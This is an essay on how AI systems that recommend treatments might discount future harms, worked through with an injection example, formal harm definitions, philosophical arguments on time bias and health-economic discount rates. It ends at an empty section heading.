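# Discounting harms over time in machine decisions, with medical injections and tests as examples

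## What it means to discount a harm

To discount a harm is to give it less weight because it comes later. Suppose a patient asks an AI system whether to have an injection that will leave her arm sore today but protect her from an illness decades from now. The system has to compare the soreness with the illness. The injection looks worthwhile if the future illness counts for as much as the same illness now, but it may not be if the future illness counts for much less.

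Economists have argued about discounting for roughly a century, at first over saving and public investment. Health economists later applied the method to years of life, and engineers who train machines by reward use the same arithmetic to set how much later rewards count. A machine that recommends treatments could give later harms the same weight as immediate ones, reduce their weight by a constant proportion each year, reduce it steeply at first and then more slowly, or adopt the patient's own time preferences.

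### The discount function

A discount function, D(t), is the weight given now to a harm or benefit that arrives after a delay t. By convention D(0) = 1, so a harm today counts in full. If D(10) is 0.7, a harm ten years off counts seven-tenths as much as the same harm today. The discount rate is the proportion by which that weight falls per unit of time. The discount factor, written δ in economics and γ in machine learning, is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight at each time step.

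Exponential discounting keeps the rate constant:

D(t) = δ^t, where δ = 1/(1 + r)

With r at 3 per cent a year, the weight is 0.97 after one year, 0.74 after ten and 0.55 after twenty. Each year of delay reduces the remaining weight by the same share, a little under 3 per cent.

Hyperbolic discounting lets the rate fall as the delay grows:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 0.05, the weight is 0.95 after one year, 0.67 after ten and 0.50 after twenty. The first year removes 4.8 per cent of the weight and the twenty-first only 2.4 per cent, and a falling rate of this kind can make someone switch between two dated outcomes merely because both have drawn nearer. (The 3 per cent and the 0.05 are illustrations, not recommendations.)

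A later harm can deserve less weight because it may never happen. The patient may die of something else first, or someone may find a remedy in the meantime. Pure time preference, by contrast, means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later.

Suppose a harm of 10 units is due in ten years. If it has a one-half chance of happening, its expected size is 5. An 80 per cent chance that the patient will be alive to suffer it reduces that to 4, and a one-in-four chance that doctors will have a complete cure by then reduces it to 3. A system that stops at 3 has only made a forecast. If it then multiplies by 0.74 because the harm is ten years away, giving 2.2, it has also applied a pure time preference. Better medical data could show that the probabilities were wrong, but not that the 0.74 was. Designers who raise the discount rate "to allow for uncertainty" mix the forecast with the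 time preference, and may then count the chance of death twice.

Suppose the injection does 1 unit of harm today and prevents 3 units of harm in 30 years, if the patient lives that long. Both figures are on the same scale, and the 3 measures how bad the illness would be for her at the time she had it. Suppose also that if she is alive in 30 years, she will certainly fall ill without the injection and certainly not with it, and that no remedy will turn up. If w is D(30), the weight of a harm 30 years off, and p is the chance that she lives that long, then the injection prevents 3pw units of weighted harm and does 1 unit. An actuary can estimate p, so the dispute is over w.

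### Harm in one respect and harm on balance

An injection harms the patient in one respect, because the needle hurts, but it may not harm them on balance.

Philosophers have built accounts of harm around each of these thoughts. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses Elizabeth Harman's view that one harms someone by causing pain, discomfort, disease, disability or death. Her account requires no comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so the needle counts as a harm. On the more widely held view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. We must then first ask how the patient's life would have gone without the injection.

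An action can have a bad effect on someone without harming them. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. The broken arm is bad for Betty, but she is far better off than if she had drowned. Beckers and colleagues argue that whether Veronica harmed her depends on what else we suppose Veronica could have done. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, there was no harm. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking her arm, there may have been, depending on what we take as the normal outcome. By the same reasoning, the injection may be a harm if a painless nasal spray would have protected the patient equally well.

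In the rescue, Betty's arm and life are at stake in the same minute, whereas the patient's soreness from the injection and her illness are 30 years apart. Saying how she fares on balance therefore requires a rule for adding harms across dates. The injection is a harm in one respect under any discount function, because D(0) = 1. Whether it is a harm on balance, for a patient who lives the 30 years, depends on whether 3w is greater than 1.

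### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a quantity that a machine can compute. Their definition needs a causal model of the situation, a utility function U that scores outcomes for the person affected, and a default action for comparison. Given what the machine did and what then happened, the harm is the average, over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced for this same person, of

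max(0, U(default action, y*) − U(actual action, actual outcome))

The zero keeps gains from cancelling losses across people or possible outcomes. A parallel formula gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition of harm with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both, 80 per cent of patients survive, so a system that compares only survival rates ranks them equally. But 10 per cent of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have lived untreated, while treatment 1 causes no such deaths. To account for this difference, Richens and colleagues have the system maximise U − λh, where U is utility,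 h is harm and λ is the system's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the system simply maximises utility. At higher values, it accepts an extra unit of harm only for more than 1 + λ units of benefit. They tested this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, measuring harm against a zero dose. A somewhat lower dose than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and reduced the treatment effect by only 2 per cent.

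Now apply the definition to the injection, with no injection as the default and utility equal to minus the weighted harm. A patient who has the injection and lives the 30 years scores −1. Without it she would have scored −3w. So long as 3w is more than 1 she would have been worse off, and the harm is zero: the formula has already set the soreness off against the illness. A patient who has the injection and dies in year twelve also scores −1, but she would have scored 0, so her harm is 1. The expected harm is therefore 1 − p, and the system recommends the injection only if

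3pw − 1 > λ(1 − p)

This form of harm aversion counts against the injection because some people will die before they benefit from it, but it does not determine the value of w.

Beckers and colleagues start from a default utility instead of a default action. They count an action as harming someone if the outcome falls below the default utility and the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. Their test of causation is more permissive than asking what would have happened under the alternative, because it allows the analyst to hold some facts fixed at their actual values while changing the action. The harm is "strict" if the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) then measures the amount of harm as the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default utility and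 the utility of the better outcome.

One of their own cases has the same structure as the injection. A self-driving car swerves into a fence and slightly injures its passenger, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him badly. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary car, and imagine that it didn't swerve, the passenger is unhurt. So the swerve harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, since without it the collision would in reality have happened. Likewise, if we hold fixed that our patient never gets the illness, and imagine that she had no injection, she has neither soreness nor disease. If that outcome is the default, the injection harmed her by 1 unit, but it did not strictly harm her if 3w is more than 1.

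However, whether the injection counts as a harm depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. Beckers and colleagues deliberately combine everything that makes up the outcome into a single variable and forbid changes to its parts. If the modeller includes the illness in that variable, nothing is left to hold fixed, the only alternative to −1 is −3w, and the injection does no harm.

The two groups also disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent of patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2, and that treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. They object that with "no treatment" as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would rank above treatment 2. As a criticism of U − λh, this overlooks that the rule weighs harm against benefit and prefers no treatment to treatment 2 only when λ exceeds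 3. Still, Richens and colleagues call a relatively large λ appropriate in medicine and use 10 and 100 in the drug example, so the objection has some force.

Defaults are also a difficulty because they can change over time, even when nothing is discounted. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient must choose between a medicine that keeps her stable and an operation that will probably cure her but may kill her. If the default is full health and the risk of death is below one half, the operation has the lower expected harm. But if she has taken the medicine for years and grown used to it, Beckers and colleagues think her present state is a reasonable default. Under that default, the medicine does no harm and the operation has some expected harm.

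Both definitions, in their basic form, attach one utility to a whole outcome. When Beckers and colleagues analyse a man who may take one pill on Monday and another on Tuesday, they record a single value for no cure, a partial cure or a full one. Their causal models can include variables with dates, but the utility function still returns one number. Richens and colleagues suggest scoring brain scans by predicted quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its health, from 0 for as bad as death to 1 for full health. This score also combines decades into one number, and someone has to decide whether a year in the 2050s counts at full weight. Beckers and colleagues briefly mention this problem when they list the discount factor for future generations among the questions about utility that carry over to harm. Two designers could adopt the same definition, default and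 λ and still disagree about whether the injection harms a patient who lives the 30 years, because one set w at 0.9 and the other at 0.2.

### Causal paths and sequences of decisions

The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* contain two extensions that might be expected to change this. Only one of them does.

The extension to causal paths lets an analyst count an action's effects along some routes and not others. The injection affects the patient's welfare through both pain and immunity. If the analyst counts only the pain, with the illness held at its actual state (absent), the "direct" harm is 1. If the analyst counts both routes, the total harm for a patient who lives is zero when 3w is more than 1. This captures well the difference between harm in one respect and harm on balance. Richens and colleagues need the extension because cases with the same causal structure can call for opposite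 verdicts. A thief who takes one dollar, and so stops another thief from taking two, has harmed her victim, but someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably has not. Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of paths gives the modeller too much freedom, which is fair, although their own choice of default and variables gives about as much. Choosing paths does not separate effects by when they occur, since the comparison is still between the utilities of whole outcomes, and those utilities still include w.

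The extension to sequential decisions is another matter. Richens and colleagues sketch it for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a policy by collecting rewards step by step, and their example is a system that picks successive treatments for depression. At each step the value of an action is the expected value of

reward − λ × harm + γ × (value of what follows)

Harm here is the amount by which the reward at a step falls below what the default action would have earned at the same step. Each harm now belongs to a specific step, so γ discounts it along with everything else. The weighting of time is now explicit in the equation instead of being part of the utility.

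The injection therefore counts as a harm of 1, whether or not the patient lives to benefit, because today's reward is −1 and the default would have brought 0. Avoiding the illness counts only as a better reward 30 years later. The system recommends the injection if 3pγ^30 is greater than 1 + λ. If λ is 2, it never recommends the injection, even for a patient who is certain to live and with no discounting, because the left side cannot exceed 3. In the single-outcome version, the same λ makes no difference to a patient who is certain to live, provided 3w is more than 1.

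Suppose instead that the default is to give the injection because that is standard practice. Withholding it then counts as harmless at every step. Today, withholding it spares the patient some pain. By year 30 she is already unprotected, so no default action then would have kept her well. A designer could fix this by including her long-term prognosis in today's reward, but that would put the weighting of time back inside a single number. Richens and colleagues propose the equation for future work and report no experiment with it.

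Discounting alone does not stop a system from causing needless harm either. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective computed only from actions and actual outcomes, including cumulative discounted reward, will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how outcomes arise. The proof needs only a mild assumption about the person's utilities.

### Asimov's First Law as a planning rule

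Researchers tried to make machines account for harm in their decisions before either definition was written. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, began from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule of 1942 that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They worked with classical planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. They used constraints instead of utility functions, which they thought would require too much computation because the planner might have to examine every plan to find the best.

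Their "dont-disturb" constraint requires that a condition true at the start remain true after every action in the plan. It overrides human orders. A program told to free disk space must refuse if the only way is to delete files that have no backup. Their weaker "restore" constraint requires only that the condition be true at the end, so a program may decompress a file to print it if it compresses the file again before finishing. The user's goal takes priority over "restore", so a planner that finds no way to restore the condition drops that requirement and keeps the plan.

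Restore permits a temporary harm that the machine later undoes. Suppose the protected condition is that the patient is free of pain. Dont-disturb forbids the injection, however much illness it would prevent. Restore allows it if the soreness has gone by the time the plan ends. But a harm counts as undone once the condition is true again, so an hour of pain and 29 years of pain are equally acceptable if both are over by the end, and the rule includes no compensation for the patient. Under restore, in effect, only the last moment counts, while dont-disturb forbids harm at any moment, and neither rule can trade 1 unit of harm now against 3 later. Weld and Etzioni list such trade-offs among their open questions.

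The planner would also leave out the benefit of the injection, which is to prevent an illness 30 years later. It assumes that the machine is the only cause of change in the world, and under that assumption the patient would fall ill only if the machine made her ill.

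## The case for counting later harms equally

The simplest proposal is to set w at 1. A system that follows it gives an illness 30 years away the same weight as the same illness tomorrow, if both are equally likely. Economists call this a zero rate of pure time preference, and philosophers call it temporal neutrality.

People who disagreed about much else have defended counting later harms equally. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings a year from now should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", if he could forecast both equally well. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) quotes him and names the idea the Requirement of Equal Concern. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed with Sidgwick on this point, as *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (Scheffler, 2021) notes. Rawls held that the mere fact that something comes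 earlier or later is "not in itself a rational ground" for caring more or less about it. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had taken the same position in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination, although he also worked out some of his results with a discount rate.

### The argument from arbitrariness

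The argument behind these statements is short.

1. Nobody should give two harms different weights unless some difference between them is a reason to do so.
2. The fact that one harm is further off than another is not, by itself, such a reason.
3. So two harms that differ only in how far off they are should get the same weight.

In other words, D(t) = 1 for every t.

Meghan Sullivan defends the first premise in her book *Time Biases* (2018). In her version, as Campbell (2019) sets it out in a review, a prudentially rational person's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives the person no prudential reason to prefer one thing to the other. Sullivan thinks this principle also explains what is wrong with the endowment effect, in which people value an object differently merely because they have owned it for a while.

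Followers of David Hume reject the premise, because they think a preference can be irrational only if it rests on a false belief. Parfit answers with an imaginary man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that the days of the week are a convention. None of his beliefs is false, yet it is very hard to call his preference rational.

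The main support for the second premise is that a pain in 30 years will hurt as much when it comes as the same pain would today. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls this by far the best objection to the bias towards the near, his name for caring less about an event merely because it is further off.

Parfit also describes a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, only because the longer pain is more than a year away. A machine that counted harms fully up to a cut-off date and at half weight afterwards would choose the same way. Parfit thinks such a cut-off is indefensible, but he calls concern that fades gradually with distance in time "perhaps defensible". His imaginary men therefore count against cut-offs, but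 the case against a smooth discount curve depends entirely on the second premise. One point in favour of that premise is that a discount rate of 3 per cent a year removes 59 per cent of an illness's weight over 30 years, though nothing happens in those years to make the illness less bad.

Some people cannot consistently use the second premise. Parfit argues that a person who puts her own interests first cannot object to time preference on the ground that later pains hurt just as much, because other people's pains also hurt just as much as hers and she still gives them less weight. Nobody wants a system that recommends treatments to put itself first, so its designer can use the argument consistently. But the argument also gives the designer no reason to put this patient's pain above a stranger's, and doctors ordinarily do put their own patients first.

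*Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time-Biases* (Latham et al., 2023) separates arguments of this kind from "upshot" arguments, which try to show that a preference can leave people worse off. Sullivan also makes an upshot argument. Under her Success Principle, a rational person prefers that her life from now on go as well as possible. Suppose a designer sets w at 0.2. The later harm then counts as 3w, or 0.6, which is less than the injection's 1 unit of harm, so the system advises against the injection even for a patient who is certain to live 30 years. She suffers 3 units of harm instead of 1.

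A defender of time preference will answer that "worse off" already assumes equal weights, and Parfit agrees that the complaint begs the question against them. The complaint has more force against an adviser. Parfit says that, on every plausible theory of self-interest, we judge someone's interests by discounting for uncertainty but not for remoteness in time alone. If the patient asks a system what would be best for her, it has to answer by that standard, even if she could rationally prefer something else.

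Much of the writing on zero discounting concerns far longer delays. Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, surveyed what economists and philosophers had said about responsibility to future generations. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a rate of only 1 per cent a year, one death two thousand years ago outweighs more than 400 million deaths today. The example is effective mostly because the delay is two thousand years. Over the patient's 30 years, the same rate leaves w at 0.74. Few people would find that absurd, and it would seldom change the advice about her injection.

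### Survival weighting

Temporal neutrality allows any discounting that is based on a forecast. Rawls let a nearer advantage count for more when it was more certain, and he wanted people to consider how their situation would change. If the illness would be harder to bear at 70 than at 40, the designer should raise the 3 and leave w unchanged.

The most important forecast in the running example is p, the patient's chance of surviving the 30 years. Survival weighting multiplies the future harm by p. With w at 1, the future harm counts as 3p units against 1 unit of soreness, so the system recommends the injection when p is above one in three and advises against it when p is below.

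Suppose, for illustration, that a 40-year-old patient has a 0.8 chance of living another 30 years and a 60-year-old has a 0.3 chance. For the younger patient, the injection prevents 2.4 units of pain and is clearly worth having. For the older patient, it prevents 0.9 units, slightly less than the soreness it causes. The system counts a unit of pain the same for both patients at any date, but gives them different advice because the older patient is less likely to live long enough to benefit. The same reasoning applies to screening older patients, discussed later.

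Age matters here only as a guide to p. A very fit patient of 60 with a 0.4 chance of living until the illness should have the injection, since 3 × 0.4 is 1.2, and a patient of 40 with severe heart disease and a 0.25 chance should not. The date of the illness also matters only because it affects p. If the illness were due in ten years, and the first 60-year-old had a 0.9 chance of living that long, the injection would prevent 2.7 units and she should have it too.

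The threshold of one in three applies to a system with no special aversion to doing harm. Under the single-outcome rule of Richens and colleagues, patients who die before they benefit count against the injection a second time, which raises the threshold to (1 + λ)/(3 + λ). With λ at 1, the patient needs a 50% chance of living the 30 years.

Survival weighting can look just like a discount rate. If a patient has a 3 per cent chance of dying each year, her chance of living 30 years is 0.40, and her survival weights follow an exponential curve. With these weights, her injection prevents 1.2 units of harm, so she should have it. If the designer also adds a 3 per cent discount rate to allow for the risk of death, the calculation counts that risk twice. The 1.2 falls to 0.5, and the advice changes to not having the injection.

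Because the risk of death rises with age, a healthy adult's chance of still being alive falls slowly at first and faster later. A hyperbolic discount curve falls fastest at first, so mortality cannot explain why someone would discount the first year most steeply.

### Weaker ties to a later self

In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, where delta is the rate of pure time preference, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate should be zero. But he suspects that they have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on how one is related to the people affected. A parent, for instance, may care more about her own children than about strangers. If we may care less about distant generations because they are less closely related to us, something like a positive discount rate could follow. Mogensen also discusses Parfit's objection that such an argument gives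 no reason to discount grave harms.

Such partiality seems to have no place within one life, since the patient today and the patient in 30 years are the same person. In *Reasons and Persons*, however, Parfit argues that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter in our concern for our own future, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories, intentions and lasting desires, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. On his view, connectedness is one of the two things that give a person reason to care specially about her own later life, and if a reason for concern weakens, her concern may reasonably weaken with it. The direct links nearly always become fewer over long periods, so she may rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about a day of pain tomorrow.

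One could object that all parts of a person's future are equally hers. Parfit accepts this but thinks it trivial. A man's children and distant cousins are in one sense equally his relatives, but the cousins could not use this to claim equal shares of his estate.

Even if the argument works, it does not support the usual bias towards the near future. Parfit grants, for the sake of argument, that discounting for time itself is irrational. He notes that we are not much more closely connected to ourselves tomorrow than to ourselves next month. A discount curve based on connectedness would be almost flat at first and fall over decades, whereas people with the usual bias discount the nearest future most steeply. The curve would also differ between patients, and one whose character and aims barely change in 30 years would have little reason to discount.

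Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the argument. She considers whether to spend $100 on a good dinner tomorrow or invest it to buy a jet ski 34 years later. On Parfit's view, she could favour the woman at dinner over the old woman on the jet ski. She replies that a person either persists or does not, with no degrees in between, and that rational planning gives priority to being the same person over any other relation.

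In *Time Biases*, Sullivan adds the case of Jonathan, a stressed and outgoing lawyer who becomes quiet and peaceful on a meditation retreat. Surely, she thinks, he has no less reason beforehand to care about himself during the retreat. Campbell is not convinced. Jonathan may have had a quiet disposition all along that only the retreat brought out, in which case connectedness has not weakened. If the retreat instead changed him so deeply that he lost all his earlier goals, caring less about the man at the retreat no longer looks so irrational. Campbell's reply seems right. Sullivan's case tests Parfit's view only if the change is deep, and then our intuitions are less firm, so the case does little to settle the dispute.

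Parfit's own response is more useful to someone designing a machine. He considers a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. If the boy's connection to the man he will become is weak enough, we may be unable to call the boy irrational. But then his attitude to that man resembles his attitude to other people, such as his friends' aged parents, and it is wrong to put another person at risk of a painful death for a small pleasure. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong. He compares future selves to future generations, who cannot vote or defend themselves.

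Suppose the patient's ties to herself in 30 years are weak enough that she gives her later illness only 0.3 times the weight of harm now. She then counts its 3 units of harm as 0.9, slightly less than the 1 unit the injection causes, so the injection seems not worth having. An impartial adviser would still weigh 3 units of harm to the later self against 1 unit to the present self. Weaker connectedness might therefore excuse the patient's own discounting without giving the system any reason to copy it. Parfit thinks his conclusion also strengthens the case for overriding imprudent people, although he accepts that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake. Whether a system should defer to the patient depends partly on respect for her choice, which needs separate discussion.

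### Time preference as a taste

Perhaps caring less about later pain is no more an error than disliking the sound of squeaking chalk, which bothers some people and not others. To defend this position, Parfit invents Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly and does not regret his bias. Proximus agrees that if two pains differ only in how bad they are, he should choose the milder one. But the pains he chooses between also differ in date, and he cares about both severity and date.

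Ramsey would have said that Proximus fails to imagine later pains vividly enough, and Plato had said something similar. Parfit doubts that this is the whole explanation. He imagines a volunteer who must decide whether to endure a pain for the sake of a pleasure. The volunteer will take a pill afterwards to forget his decision, so dread and anticipation play no part, and he pictures both experiences fully before he learns when they will occur. When told that the pain would come now and the pleasure in a year, he mildly prefers to have neither. He then learns that the pleasure would come now and the pain in a year, and Parfit thinks he would probably accept both. Since he pictured both experiences before he knew the dates, a lack of vividness cannot explain the change. This argument relies on Parfit's guess about what the volunteer would choose. Still, it would be unwise to rest the case for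 w = 1 on the claim that everyone who discounts is confused.

A better reply is that tastes and time preferences belong in different parts of the calculation. Parfit accepts that liking or disliking a physical sensation cannot be irrational. He loves cold showers, for example, and others hate them. Such tastes change how good or bad an experience is for the person having it. If the patient has an unusual horror of needles, the injection does her more than 1 unit of harm, and the system should use the higher figure. But her time preference does not change how bad the illness will be in 30 years. A designer can therefore take all her likes and dislikes into account and still keep w at 1, although this does not prove that Proximus is irrational.

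### The past and future operations

The hardest case for temporal neutrality compares past pain with pain later the same day. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He needs a painful but completely safe operation, for which he cannot have an anaesthetic, and the hospital makes patients forget it afterwards. The nurse knows that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check which is true, he hopes that he had the longer operation yesterday.

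Parfit thinks most people share this preference, although it favours a life with nine more hours of agony. The preference does not depend on amnesia. In a second version, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. It was either five hours with nothing more to come, or two hours with another hour due today. He again prefers the first. He calls this the bias towards the future, and it can hide the bias towards the near. People often choose to have a painful treatment sooner because they want to get it behind them, so their choice does not show that they weigh near and far pains equally.

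If the patient's preference is reasonable, Rawls's claim is too sweeping, because the date of a pain sometimes does matter in itself. Someone who accepts caring less about past pain then needs a reason to condemn caring less about pain in the far future. Our inability to affect the past does not seem to explain the difference, since a prisoner who faces torture he cannot prevent does not regard it as if it were already over. Perhaps the reason is that time passes, so every future pain will one day be present and no past pain will be present again. This would justify ignoring the past while treating the near and far future alike, though Parfit suspects that the argument may assume what it is meant to prove.

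Greene and Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that nobody can consistently reject the bias towards the near while keeping the bias towards the future, and that we should give up both. A patient without either bias would hope for the one hour of surgery still to come rather than the ten hours yesterday. Campbell points out that Sullivan's own principles conflict in this case. If the patient wants her life from now on to go as well as possible, she should hope for the ten hours yesterday, but if she ignores arbitrary differences, she should hope for the single hour. Campbell suggests that Sullivan restate the Success Principle so that it covers a person's whole life.

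A system that recommends treatments doesn't need to settle this dispute. The patient's past pains are the same whatever it advises, so they cancel out of any comparison between having the injection and not having it. Both harms in the running example are in her future. The operations case compares past pain with future pain, so it doesn't show how the weight of a pain should change between tomorrow and 30 years from now. It weakens one argument for setting w at 1, the claim that timing never matters, but it doesn't support any lower figure, because someone could think that past pain counts for nothing and that all future pain counts equally.

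If anything, the bias towards the future favours the injection. By next week the soreness will be over and the patient will hardly care about it, but without the injection the illness would still be ahead of her.

Parfit also found that the bias weakens when the pain is someone else's. He imagines that he is in exile and hears that his dying mother will suffer for months. A day later he learns that she has already suffered those months and died. He thinks he would be only a little less distressed, although he is completely indifferent to his own past pains. Sullivan explains the difference by evolution. Strong feelings about the immediate future helped our ancestors because they could do something about it, but they had little control over other people's futures. A medical adviser is always judging someone else's pain, so its position is more like the son's than like that of a patient relieved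 that his own pain is over. But Parfit's case compares past suffering with future suffering. It doesn't show how people weigh another person's pain next week against her pain in 30 years.

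## The case for a constant yearly rate

Public bodies that decide which treatments to fund mostly discount future health at a constant yearly rate, commonly between 1.5 and 5 per cent, rather than weighting it the same as present health. Economists argue that a constant rate lets people keep to their plans. Health economists defend a rate above zero by arguing that health costs money, and money kept for a year earns a return.

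### Samuelson's model and his doubts about it

The standard model comes from a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write it, a person at date t values the years ahead of her at

Σ D(k) × u(c at date t + k), where D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k

Here c is what she consumes in a period, u is her well-being in that period, k is the number of periods from now and ρ is her discount rate. She multiplies her well-being in each period by that period's weight and adds up the results. Harms count as negative well-being. At 3.5 per cent, a treatment that causes 1 unit of harm today and 2 units in ten years has a weighted harm of 1 + 2 × 0.71, or 2.42 units.

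Samuelson used discounting only as a step in measuring how much satisfaction people get from extra income, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He was not trying to tell anyone how to weigh the future. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spends it gradually over that period while the rest earns interest. An observer who knows the interest rate and her discount rate can work out from her spending how quickly extra income loses its value for her.

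He also acknowledged the model's "serious limitations". He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a discounted sum, and he disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists still soon used the model as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attributed this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from a set of axioms, which made it look better founded, but he did not argue that it was plausible as psychology or as a guide to choice.

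Two of the model's assumptions matter for medical advice. The first is that well-being in each period does not depend on what happens in other periods. Apart from discounting, ten sore days in a row then count the same as ten spread over a year, even if the patient finds unbroken pain much harder to bear. Samuelson later admitted that the wine he drank yesterday affects how much he wants today. The second assumption is that a single rate covers everything a person cares about. Frederick and colleagues remark that if people discounted different things at different rates, we would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". Whether health and money should share a rate is the main dispute in health economics.

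### Keeping to a plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who makes the best plan she can today will still want to follow it later, if she learns nothing new in the meantime. He assumed that the discount on an outcome depends only on how far off it is, and proved that she will always want to keep to her plan only if her discount rate is constant. Samuelson had already noticed that a constant rate is sufficient for this, but he did not show that it is necessary.

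Suppose a patient needs an operation and can have it in ten years, when it will cause 10 units of harm, or in eleven years, when it will cause 11. At a constant yearly rate of 3.5 per cent, the two harms count today as 7.09 and 7.53, so she plans to have the earlier operation. When the ten years have passed, they count as 10 and 10.63. The later operation is still 6 per cent worse, so she keeps to her plan.

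Now suppose her weights are 0.80 for a harm one year off, 0.50 for ten years and 0.48 for eleven. Today the operations count as 5 and 5.28, so she again plans to have the earlier one. Ten years later, the operation due that day counts as 10 and the one a year off counts as 8.8. She chooses the later one and suffers the greater harm, although nothing about either operation has changed. An AI system with these weights would recommend the earlier operation for years and then advise her to wait when the day came.

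To rule out such a switch, she must give year eleven the same weight relative to year ten when year ten is ten years away as when it arrives. So D(11)/D(10) must equal D(1)/D(0). The same must hold for every pair of neighbouring years, so each year's weight is a fixed fraction δ of the previous year's, and D(t) = δ^t. In Strotz's example, 1958 matters as much relative to 1957 in 1957 as it did in 1956, so someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 has no reason to change the division in 1957.

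This is a strong argument for a constant rate, but it does not show what the rate should be. A system with a rate of zero, which counts all future harms equally, never overturns its plans in this way, and neither does one that discounts at 50 per cent a year. Strotz's result therefore gives no reason to prefer a rate of 3.5 per cent to zero.

The result also allows the total weight on a future harm to fall at a varying rate. Strotz let people give extra weight to a calendar date, such as a birthday, which causes no inconsistency because the weight stays with the date as it approaches. Survival weights cause no inconsistency either, because a patient's chance of reaching 71 is the same fraction of her chance of reaching 70 whether she is now 40 or 69, provided her health and the mortality tables do not change. A designer can therefore multiply a constant discount factor by a realistic survival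 curve without making the system reverse its advice.

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who discounts at a varying rate and so is in conflict with himself over time, as long as he foresees the conflict and allows for it. He thought most of us start out favouring the near future too heavily to be consistent, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan at a constant rate. He asked which constant rate we should teach people, if we ought to teach them one, but gave no answer.

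### Why health economists discount QALYs

Health economists usually compare treatments by their cost per QALY. Discounting the costs is uncontroversial. If a safe investment pays 2 per cent, a health service that delays spending 100 euros for a year will have 102, so a bill of 100 euros next year is equivalent to about 98 today. It is less obvious that economists should discount the QALYs in the same way, because nobody can invest a year of health and earn interest on it.

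In 1977, Milton Weinstein and William Stason gave the classic argument for discounting future health. Cost-effectiveness analysis values health in money. If a future dollar counts for less than a present one, and a dollar is worth the same amount of health at both dates, then future health must also count for less than present health.

Suppose a health service values a QALY at £20,000 whenever it occurs, and discounts money at 3.5 per cent a year. A QALY in ten years will be worth £20,000 then, which is equivalent to £14,178 today, or 0.71 of the value of a QALY today. The service is therefore discounting health at 3.5 per cent a year too, even if it didn't intend to.

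This argument assumes that the value of a QALY in money stays the same, which is its weak point. In *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, Keeler and Cretin (1983) state that the two rates must be equal if health can be converted into money on terms that do not change over time. If people instead become richer and will pay 2 per cent more for a QALY each year, a QALY in ten years is worth £24,380 at that date and £17,283 today, or 0.86 of a QALY now. That corresponds to a discount rate on health of just under 1.5 per cent. On this view, the service can apply a lower rate to health without contradicting itself, because it expects health to become more valuable relative to money.

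The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for England's health service, recently raised the price it will accept as reasonable for a QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) points out that NICE left its discount rate unchanged. One increase does not establish a steady trend, and some of it may only make up for inflation, but it does show that analysts have to defend the assumption of a constant price for health.

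### The postponement paradox

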